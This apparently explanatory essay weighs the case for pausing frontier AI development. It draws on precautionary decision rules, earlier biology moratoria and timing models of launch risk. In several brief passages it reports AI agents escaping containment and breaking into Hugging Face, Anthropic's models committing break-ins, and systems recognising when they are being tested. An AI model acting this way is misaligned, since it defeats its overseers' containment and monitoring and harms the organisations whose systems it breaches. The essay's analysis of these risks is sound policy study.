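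Maximin, a strict worst-case rule, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It cannot settle whether to pause AI development if the worst outcome is extinction both with and without a pause, because the two options tie. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses a broader objection from the philosopher Martin Peterson that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule when stated precisely.

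A more workable rule is to choose the option that makes catastrophe least likely and to give ordinary costs much less weight. If racing ahead carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and a pause carried 4%, the rule would favour the pause. If a badly enforced pause carried 12%, it would favour racing ahead. Because this rule can rank the options, it avoids Sunstein's objection, but it depends on comparing probabilities that nobody can calculate well.

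Scher and colleagues do make such a comparison for one danger. They concede that their treaty would give governments powers that could help an authoritarian ruler, but argue that a race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That judgement is reasonable if AI companies face little oversight, but weaker if embedded evaluators and regulators gain real powers.

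*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes between two reasons for giving the worst outcomes extra weight. One is aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of unknown probabilities. The other is avoidance of risk, which gives worse outcomes more weight even when everyone knows the odds. The article favors the second. In Sunstein's example, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. If precaution about AI rests on avoidance of risk, a cautious public could still refuse to proceed even if experts all agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 2%.

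### Is the danger too speculative?

Opponents reply that people can imagine a catastrophe for any technology, and that taking precautions against every imagined catastrophe would stop all development. Defenders of precaution accept this. The philosopher Hopster writes that a scenario should reach a minimum level of plausibility before it justifies precautions, and notes that an earlier author called this an "anti-paranoia requirement".

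Loss of control over AI reaches that level. Some parts of the scenario, such as agents escaping and working together, have already happened on a small scale in the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody has observed an AI system with a lasting aim of taking power, or with the ability to do so against determined opposition. On Sunstein's sliding scale, this evidence justifies more than research and disclosure. Whether it justifies the strictest control, a worldwide halt, depends on how people judge the parts that have not been observed.

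Amodei, quoted by Haggstrom, doubts predictions from first principles because he thinks people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about them turn out wrong. His experience is relevant, and his warning applies to any long chain of reasoning about future systems. But as Haggstrom replies, someone who has learned from experience that the dire predictions are wrong should be able to explain which step fails. A general record of surprises supports neither side, because surprises can also be bad. Amodei's own estimate of the risk also shows that he does not consider the danger negligible, despite his doubts about the theory.

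### Can anyone supply the required proof?

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) places a strict burden of proof on developers, who must establish that their technology is safe when they deploy it and for as long as it operates. The paper suggests a temporary moratorium, similar to the one on human cloning, on AGI research but not on other AI research. It concedes that complete proof is unlikely in some domains, so a moratorium that required it might never end.

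Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the restrictions without proof of safety, once researchers have solved alignment problems for years and agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse exist, and the remaining development takes place in a cautious project under global monitoring. These conditions resemble those under which people accept other dangerous technologies, and a research field could in principle meet them.

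Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems more capable than any that the treaty would allow. Researchers would therefore build their record of success on weaker systems, and a sceptic could always argue that this is weak evidence about stronger ones. Supporters of step-by-step assessment face the same difficulty when they apply old lessons to new models. A moratorium gives researchers more time to find a theory of why trained models behave as they do, and such a theory might apply to stronger systems even if a list of past successes would not. If nobody finds one, Scher and colleagues will have to accept weaker evidence or keep the halt.

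### Medicines, aircraft and software

The law already places the burden of proof differently for different technologies, roughly as follows in the United States:

| Technology | Who must show what beforehand | Before which step | What usually counts as enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The maker must show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use | Sale to patients | Clinical trials in which the benefits outweigh the known risks |
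| Airliners | The manufacturer must show that the design meets airworthiness rules | Carrying passengers | Analysis and tests, with a target of about one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would destroy the aircraft |
| Ordinary software | In most cases, nobody has to show anything | None | No standard; a person who suffers harm must make a case afterwards |

Frontier AI grew out of ordinary software, and US law still treats it much the same way. That made sense when a faulty program crashed a computer and its author could release a fix the next day, but it makes less sense for a model that can break into well-defended systems.

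A good practical reason to put more of the burden on developers is that they are best placed to produce the evidence. Sunstein mentions a colleague, Jonathan Wiener, who supports moving the burden for this reason but warns that it can lead to too much regulation. AI companies have the models, the training records and the staff who know them, while outside investigators have had only brief access.

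Medicine also shows that those who bear the burden of proof need not prove perfect safety. Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect, but regulators approve a drug if its benefits justify the remaining risk, then watch for rare harms and withdraw it if necessary. As Sunstein says of moving the burden in general, everything depends on what the people who bear it have to show. A medical AI adviser could meet a similar standard, because a hospital can test it on a limited number of patients and stop using it if problems appear.

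Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers don't need to make their full safety case until they sell a product or carry passengers. Before then, a chemist can make a new compound and a test pilot can fly a prototype, because a failure would harm only a few people who accepted the risk. A moratorium on large training runs would require evidence of safety before the model exists. Nuclear power is a closer precedent, since an American company needs a licence before it builds a reactor.

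Regulators can assess a reactor from its design because engineers know how its materials behave. For a planned AI model, they have only a training method and an amount of compute, from which they cannot reliably predict what the model will do. The most capable systems may still need permission before anyone builds them, as reactors do. But until regulators can make such predictions, developers can seldom show in advance that a system will be safe, nor can critics show that it will be dangerous. Whichever side the rules require to supply the evidence will therefore usually lose.

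## What earlier scientific moratoria found out

Biologists have had to decide at least three times whether to continue work that nobody could show to be either safe or dangerous. In 1974 they stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In 2014 the US government stopped paying for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Since 2015 scientists have called for a halt to heritable genome editing, which makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that later generations inherit. The organisers of the 2023 letter cited the 1974 halt as their precedent.

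| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Researchers worldwide, voluntarily | Researchers with US government funding | Almost everyone, under national laws and professional norms |
| Question to answer | Could altered bacteria or viruses spread disease? | Do the benefits justify the risk of starting a pandemic? | Is it safe for the child, and does society want it? |
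| Did anyone finish the assessment? | Not before work resumed | Yes, but it gave no reliable total risk | No |
| What ended the halt | Rules for containment | A review of each risky project | It has not ended |
| What people learned later | The feared hazards did not appear | The new review did not settle the dispute | One small team could break the norm |

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the virus's DNA would also copy itself in bacteria. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH),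 the main US funder of medical research, when it wrote the rules for such work, tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg put the experiment off, but by 1973 other researchers had moved a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the halt to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The second condition turned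 out to be important because it let scientists restart without knowing how dangerous the molecules were, as long as they could keep them in the laboratory.

Some scientists protested, but everybody observed the moratorium, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end it. They had few new data. Fredrickson recalls that one working group was frustrated to find that the answers would eventually have to come from the experiments it wanted to restrict.

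Molecular biologists could have learned some of the missing facts earlier by asking bacteriologists, without doing any of the forbidden experiments. Two British scientists presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its plasmids (small rings of DNA) to other gut bacteria. One of them, Ephraim Anderson, asked the members of another working group to raise their hands if they had handled germs that could cause epidemics, and they admitted having too little experience. The meeting moved too fast for people to think the evidence through, and the fear that K-12 could turn into a dangerous germ lasted until another conference dismissed it in 1977.

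The British biologist Sydney Brenner pushed for a way to resume work without settling the argument about hazards. Researchers could breed bacteria, and choose viruses and plasmids, that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five opposed the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the request for the moratorium. Watson wanted to end the moratorium without the strict categories that one working group had proposed.

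The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment and matched each to an estimated risk. At the lowest, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they needed air locks, showers, filtered air and weakened organisms that had passed rigorous tests. Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: using DNA from highly dangerous germs, using toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product. The organisers conceded that no one knew whether bacteria carrying DNA from plants or animals could infect higher organisms. They recommended starting with strict protection and changing it as knowledge improved.

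An NIH committee adopted these provisions as interim rules the next day, ending the general halt after seven months. Detailed guidelines followed in June 1976. They combined four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4, with three grades of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. At EK2, researchers had to use altered bacteria of which, on average, no more than one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in which the bacteria were fed to animals to confirm that survival rate.

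Even with a survival rate of one in 100 million, a large culture could leave many bacteria alive. A dense culture can hold a billion bacteria per millilitre, so 10 litres would contain about 10 trillion. If all of them escaped, 100,000 might survive. This is why the guidelines combined weak bacteria with secure rooms, and why the size of an experiment mattered.

The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop the research until NIH had completed a full environmental impact statement. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson thought it more urgent to let the work proceed, so he issued the guidelines first, and NIH finished the statement sixteen months later. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none became law. NIH could still enforce its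 guidelines on most researchers because it funded most of their work.

In January 1978, American and European virologists met in Ascot, England, and concluded that putting a virus's DNA into bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself. NIH adopted most of their recommendations that December. Its revised guidelines also suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.

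Scientists had other reasons to relax the rules besides the evidence. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that European biologists had feared from the start that the Americans would keep exploring their first results while asking everyone else to wait. Later the competitive pressure fell on the Americans. A French committee approved an experiment in a P3 laboratory that the United States allowed only at the stricter P4 level, and American newspapers reported that Europeans were already doing work forbidden in the United States. A European organisation had also begun its own safety test, using DNA from a mouse virus. None of the altered molecules was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, but the organisation's advisers could not cite these results until February 1980, more than a year after the main relaxation of the rules. By then a costly high-containment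 laboratory in Heidelberg was becoming unnecessary.

Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer wrote that researchers had done millions of experiments without incident, and that the people who had seen no risk had been right. Fredrickson rightly thought it unfair to use such hindsight against the decisions of 1975. Wearing a seat belt isn't a mistake just because you don't crash. But the good outcome is weak evidence that the staged rules would have worked against a real hazard, because no such hazard tested them. Berg himself was less sure in 1977, during the public quarrel, when he told an interviewer he didn't know whether he would do it again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

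### The gain-of-function pause, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The disputed experiments make a virus deadlier or better at spreading, usually to learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In 2014 accidents at US government laboratories revived concern about these experiments.

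On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected about twenty projects at first, and officials later let about half of them continue. It did not bind private or foreign laboratories that took no federal money. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits of this gain-of-function (GOF) research, and then to recommend how to judge proposed experiments. NSABB's *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015) describes both tasks.

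NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for the assessment, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The study took eight months. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) has three parts, covering accidents, deliberate misuse, and benefits. Only the part on accidents is fully quantitative. Even that part compares the risk from an altered virus with the risk from the natural one instead of estimating the total risk, because laboratories had too few reliable records of human error to estimate the total well.

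Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is the number of accidents per year, multiplied by the chance that an accident starts an outbreak, multiplied by the deaths an outbreak would cause:

risk = a × s × d

If an alteration doubles the chance that an accident starts an outbreak (s) and makes the number of deaths in an outbreak (d) five times as large, the altered virus is ten times as risky as the natural one. The accident rate (a) cancels out of this comparison. The comparison is enough to rank experiments, but a government deciding whether to allow any of them needs the total risk, which depends on a. Suppose the altered virus has a 2% chance of starting an outbreak after an accident and would then kill 5 million people. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year if there is one accident every thousand years, and one a year if there is one every hundred thousand years.

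Casagrande's team had even less evidence on deliberate misuse, since a thief or terrorist chooses when to act and there are few past cases. They called that part "semi-quantitative". Benefits are hard to compare with either kind of risk, because nobody knows in advance which experiment will lead to a better vaccine.

Outsiders had little time to check any of this. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that he had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and he examined only the chapter on accidents.

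NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), dated 24 May, records the board's meeting to finalise its recommendations. The board judged that only a small share of gain-of-function studies were risky enough to need extra oversight. The pause nevertheless continued until 19 December 2017, two years after Gryphon delivered its report, when the health department set up a process to review proposals for experiments that could create or enhance a potential pandemic virus. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Gryphon's assessment helped officials decide which experiments needed review, but they could not use it to determine how much risk to accept.

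In the first years of the new process, reviewers examined only a handful of projects, and critics doubted that it caught enough of the dangerous ones. Speculation that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak revived the debate, and the board recommended changes (COLA, *Overseeing Gain of Function Research in the U.S*, 2023). The White House published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later.

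On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to start, President Trump ordered a new halt. His order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until officials had written a replacement policy. NIH then suspended dozens of studies. The order improved on the first halt by giving officials a deadline of 120 days to write the policy, but the deadline passed in September without one. Researchers who could have worked under the 2024 rules had to keep waiting for new ones.

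### Calls to halt heritable genome editing

In the 2010s CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier to edit human embryos. In early 2015 two groups of scientists published calls not to use it to make babies. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 article, notes that the debate followed the 1970s pattern of informal talks, a published call and then a conference. The conference took place in Washington that December. Its organisers wrote that it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

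The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions. Laboratory research can help meet the first, but no experiment can show that society agrees, and the organisers did not say who would decide when it does.

In 1995, Berg and Singer had reported an even stricter demand. They wrote that many scientists thought nobody should consider changing the human germ line without clear medical benefit and "absolute assurance of complete safety". Both had helped to restart recombinant DNA research with very little data. The stricter standard for germ-line editing is defensible because researchers can keep a weakened bacterium in a sealed room and destroy it, whereas an edited child cannot give consent, and any harm may pass to that child's descendants. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can also avoid it by testing embryos.

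In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Almost everyone accepted the norm against such experiments, but it did not stop one small team, and the world learned of the twins only after they were born. The norm did help to make him an outcast instead of a pioneer, and no wave of similar births followed.

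In March 2019, eighteen scientists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a fixed-term moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow particular uses if it gave public notice, took part in international discussion, and judged that its people broadly agreed. They would have let laboratory research continue as long as nobody started a pregnancy. No binding worldwide moratorium followed, although a survey published in 2020 found 75 countries that prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none that expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used annual budget laws since 2015 to prevent the drug regulator from considering such trials.

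The organisers of a third international summit concluded in 2023 that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium, while new companies were raising money to develop the technique. Earlier, in 2020, several laboratory teams had reported that editing could delete large stretches of DNA, or even a whole chromosome, in human embryos. Scientists could gather this useful evidence without making any babies because the halt applied to the use of editing and not to research.

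### How well the comparison with AI holds

The small number of developers makes a pause on frontier AI look easier than any of these three. Hundreds of laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in the 1970s, and pupils in good high schools were doing such experiments by 1995. A few people with ordinary laboratory equipment can edit an embryo. Far fewer developers can train a frontier model, and the Future of Life Institute called them "a very small pool of actors" in 2023. Better training methods will increase their number.

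Commercial stakes make an AI pause harder. The scientists asked to pause recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were mostly academics, who lost time and perhaps priority for a discovery. Products made with recombinant DNA began to arrive in steadily growing numbers only in the mid-1980s. AI companies already have customers and investors, and could lose both to a rival. Biologists also worried about rivals, though most of theirs were colleagues in allied countries. NIH could also withdraw a scientist's funding, but no public funder has that power over the leading AI companies.

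Asilomar may be the wrong model for a pause that covers China as well as the United States. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the conference, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty among states that took effect the following month. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is more like the convention. Scientists at Asilomar could decide in four days partly because they did not have to negotiate on behalf of governments.

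The largest difference is containment. The scientists at Asilomar could restart because they expected to have bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, and researchers could test whether the bacteria were that weak by growing them or feeding them to animals. Nobody has built a comparable weakness into a frontier model, which works just as well on someone else's computers if they are powerful enough. AI agents can also look for a way out, as OpenAI's did before they broke into Hugging Face, while bacteria do not. Developers can improve containment and monitoring, as OpenAI has done since, but they cannot yet say how many escapes to expect in a hundred million attempts.

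Biologists also had more time to learn about a hazard that stayed the same. NIH could relax its rules for K-12 because researchers kept using that strain, so each year of safe work was evidence that the next would be safe. Frontier models don't stay the same for that long, so rules that loosen with experience, as the NIH guidelines did, would need to tighten again for each much more capable model until it had its own safety record.

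The three cases differ most in whether the halt prevented the research needed to end it. The recombinant DNA halt partly did, so scientists resumed work under containment before they had answers about the risks. The gain-of-function assessment relied mainly on accident records, existing studies and mathematical models, so consultants could complete it during the pause. In genome editing, researchers could still study edited embryos without starting a pregnancy.

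A pause on frontier training falls somewhere between these. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but not abilities that appear only in larger ones. A rule like the one for genome editing, which allows research but restricts use, would let them study those abilities too, but an AI system can do damage while its developers are still testing it. The rule adopted at Asilomar is a closer fit. It allowed less dangerous experiments behind barriers and postponed those that no available barrier could contain. To apply it to AI, a developer would first have to show that its barriers can contain a model more capable than any it has tested.

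## Weighing the cost of delay against the danger

The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 gave up seven months of research. People could lose far more from a halt to frontier AI if the technology would otherwise cure diseases and save lives. Several researchers have put this loss and the danger into one equation to calculate how long to wait. Their answers range from not at all to more than a decade, mainly because they assume different values for a few numbers that nobody has measured.

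### The simplest timing rule

Damon Binder published a very simple model of the choice between launching and waiting in 2021, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it as a trade-off between two dangers. Launching a superintelligent system carries a one-off risk, which falls as safety research advances. Waiting exposes humanity to a background hazard, the yearly chance of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

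If m is the background hazard and p(t) is the launch risk after t years, the chance of surviving both is

W(t) = e^(−mt) · (1 − p(t))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and it shrinks at the rate m. The second is the chance of a safe launch, and it grows at the proportional rate −p′(t)/(1 − p(t)). The best moment to launch is when the two rates are equal:

−p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) = m

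People should therefore keep waiting as long as further delay raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the background hazard lowers the chance of surviving to see it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the launch risk is 10% and falls each year by a tenth of its current value. After one year it is 9%, so the chance of a safe launch has risen from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of 1.1%. If the background hazard is 0.5% a year, waiting is worthwhile for about seven and a half years, until the launch risk is about 4.5%. If the background hazard is 2% a year, launching at once is better.

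The rule depends on the assumptions that there is a single moment of launch, that the rates are known, and that safety improves while people wait. If nobody does safety research, p(t) stays the same and waiting only adds danger.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom counts a much larger harm from waiting: people keep dying of ordinary causes, about 170,000 every day. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. His paper considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

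On average, they have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would find treatments that reverse ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching now kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

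Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x can be as high as about 97%.

This result compares launching now with never launching, so it is not an argument against a temporary pause. It also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 of today's years and 40 are worth about 18, which lowers the highest acceptable risk to 44%.

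The inequality also leaves out people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even though it wouldn't change their expected remaining years. Bostrom corrects for this with a figure from health economics, which alone lowers the limit only to about 93%.

### How long to wait for safer systems

Bostrom next lets the launch risk fall over time, as Binder does. Let m₀ be the death rate today, m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the launch risk. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

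p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This is nearly Binder's rule with ordinary death as the background hazard. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. His formula then gives these waits:

| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
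| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a steady, moderate pace. If research is fast, it soon removes most of the risk, and if it is very slow, people would die waiting for small improvements. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all, the best choice is never to launch. In the table, launching immediately is the best choice when the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, a result most people would reject.

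A short delay would mean fewer deaths than Bostrom's formula implies, because its annual death rate of 2.5% is more than three times the real one. About 8.2 billion people are alive and 170,000 die each day, which comes to 0.76% a year. The formula applies the same death rate at every age, but most people die late in life. The error shrinks over a long delay, as the people alive today grow older, but it matters for a pause of a year or two. For example, if the launch risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch at once at a death rate of 2.5% but wait at the real rate.

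By the same figures, about 31 million people would die during a six-month pause and 62 million during a one-year pause. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 82 million deaths, so a one-year pause saves more lives than are lost during it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. This threshold is too high, because it is right only if superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths on the day it launched. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most patients.

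### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch a superintelligent system today, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time until AGI is ready and any deliberate pause between then and full deployment. He expects moderate progress on safety before AGI exists, because researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, he expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years, and little after that. Safety work is therefore most valuable just after AGI arrives, and the best pause at that point often lasts months or a few years.

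In many of Bostrom's scenarios, people should also hurry to reach that point. In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years, but the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023 rests on a similar belief.

Bostrom also works out what to do when nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. He gives equal weight to seven possible launch risks between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. Before counting any safety improvements, a single pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they do not, rather than set a date in advance. But these calculations leave out the problem of systems that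 recognise when they are being tested.

A more basic problem with hurrying to harbor is that in Bostrom's equations, the risk of AI catastrophe arises only at launch. He considers that almost-finished systems might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and finds that this shortens the best pause. But, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, a system can also do damage during testing. That is a reason to move more slowly before launch, and he leaves it out of his calculation of how fast to go.

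Bostrom ends by listing fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If the pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later, more useful one. An exemption for national security could move development into the military, which is less open. If campaigners warn of a catastrophe that does not come, fewer people may listen to them next time. A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced.

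A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that most of the people who control the launch date will not be very old or very ill, so they can wait. When the date arrives, their successors may be in the same position and postpone the launch again. He therefore prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it would end automatically when a competitor catches up. But he also says the leading companies are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short.

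### Whose lives count, and who decides

Bostrom counts only people alive today, which leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. He acknowledges this and saves the wider question for later work. In a 2003 paper, he argued that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

The best time to launch depends heavily on whether the aim is to protect existing people or to ensure humanity's survival. In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. On Bostrom's figures for the lives of existing people, the launch should be immediate. If the aim is humanity's survival, ordinary deaths don't count as background hazard, because humanity survives them. If we assume, for illustration, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 22 years,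 until the launch risk is below 1%.

On life extension, Bostrom replies that 1,400 years is a cautious figure, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He also considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, which would justify much longer waits because the young would have the most to lose. He rejects it, partly because old people do not seem to hold it. In a 1998 study he cites by Tsevat and colleagues, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not evidence about whether AI could extend them.

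The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient agrees to an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, whether or not they agreed. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that a society that gives priority to the worst off should also launch earlier. These arguments address which date is fair but leave open Haggstrom's question of who may choose it. Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

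### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

Binder and Bostrom mainly ask how quickly a system becomes safer, while Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how people find out whether a technology is dangerous. People can learn by doing, which means using or developing more of the technology, or by waiting, which means keeping its scale fixed as time passes. Learning by doing is risky when nobody can undo the added use or development, and waiting delays the benefits.

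A two-period example with invented numbers illustrates the choice. A technology is good with a probability of 80% and bad with a probability of 20%. In each period, every unit in use does 1 point of good if the technology is good and 3 points of harm if it is bad. A company can use 0, 1 or 10 units, and it cannot later reduce the number. The average results over both periods are:

| Plan | If people learn only by using it | If people learn only by waiting |
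|---|---|---|
| Use 10 units at once | 4 | 4 |
| Use 1 unit, then 10 if the technology is good | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Use none, then decide | 2 | 8 |

One unit gives an average of 0.2 points in the first period. In the second, there is an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 3, which adds an average of 7.4. A full pause is slightly better if time alone reveals the truth, but much worse if only use reveals it, because the decision after the pause is then no better informed than the one before it.

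According to Koh and Sanguanmoo, earlier economic work on regulation allowed for only one kind of learning. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the 2023 letter, and Todd Lensman assumed learning by waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). That assumption makes delay look attractive because, as the last column of the table shows, a small trial reveals nothing that the regulator would not learn by waiting. Researchers who assume learning by doing will tend to find delay unattractive.

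Koh and Sanguanmoo then add a company whose interests differ from society's. The company may gain more than its share if the technology is good, or suffer less than its share if the technology is bad, and it may know things that the regulator does not. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, and the company can do as it likes below the cap.

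Suppose the company in the example receives all the benefits but bears only a third of the harm. Without regulation, it would use 10 units at once, and society would get 4 points. If the regulator learns only from use, it should allow 1 unit in the first period and 10 in the second if the results are good. Society would then get 7.6 points.

Now suppose the company secretly knows from the start whether the technology is good. If it is bad, the company uses none, because bearing even a third of the harm would leave it worse off. If it is good, the company uses 1 unit and then 10. Society's average rises to 8.8. When a company that is keener than society to expand has reason to hold back, society has even more reason to want it to. The regulator does worst when the company knows nothing extra, and even then the regulator does as well as if it had made the decisions itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo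 prove that no other policy has a better worst case.

They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only the adaptive speed limit both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon the limit later. That matters because companies may doubt that a government will keep to a rule once circumstances change.

A pause is a speed limit of zero growth, so the theorem does not rule it out. Whether a pause is best depends on how much harm the first trial can do. If each unit of a bad technology did 30 points of harm instead of 3, starting with 1 unit would lose 3.2 points on average, and using none would be better even if nobody learned anything. The proof also assumes that the company is never more cautious than society and that the regulator can measure and enforce the scale of the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where the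 limits should be or who should set them.

Their version of 2 June 2026 calls the 2023 letter's request premature. It says that more powerful systems had done no significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models became known the following month. These incidents weaken the claim about harm, though they also taught people a great deal. They do not prove that the letter was right about timing, because a six-month pause would have ended in 2023, almost three years before the incidents.

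### The danger of holding a model and of building the next one

Gan divides the danger from AI into two kinds. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far ability advances, regardless of how long that takes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company builds three models in turn and runs each for six months. Each step to a new model has a hazard of 0.02, and each month of running one has a hazard of 0.005. The total hazard is 3 × 0.02 + 18 × 0.005 = 0.15. If the company runs each model for a year instead, the total rises to 3 × 0.02 + 36 × 0.005 = 0.24. Slowing down increases the danger here because the company spends longer running models that are no safer. If it uses the extra time for safety research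 that halves every hazard, the total falls to 0.12.

Gan writes the monthly hazard as

λ = (h + k·v) · e^(−S)

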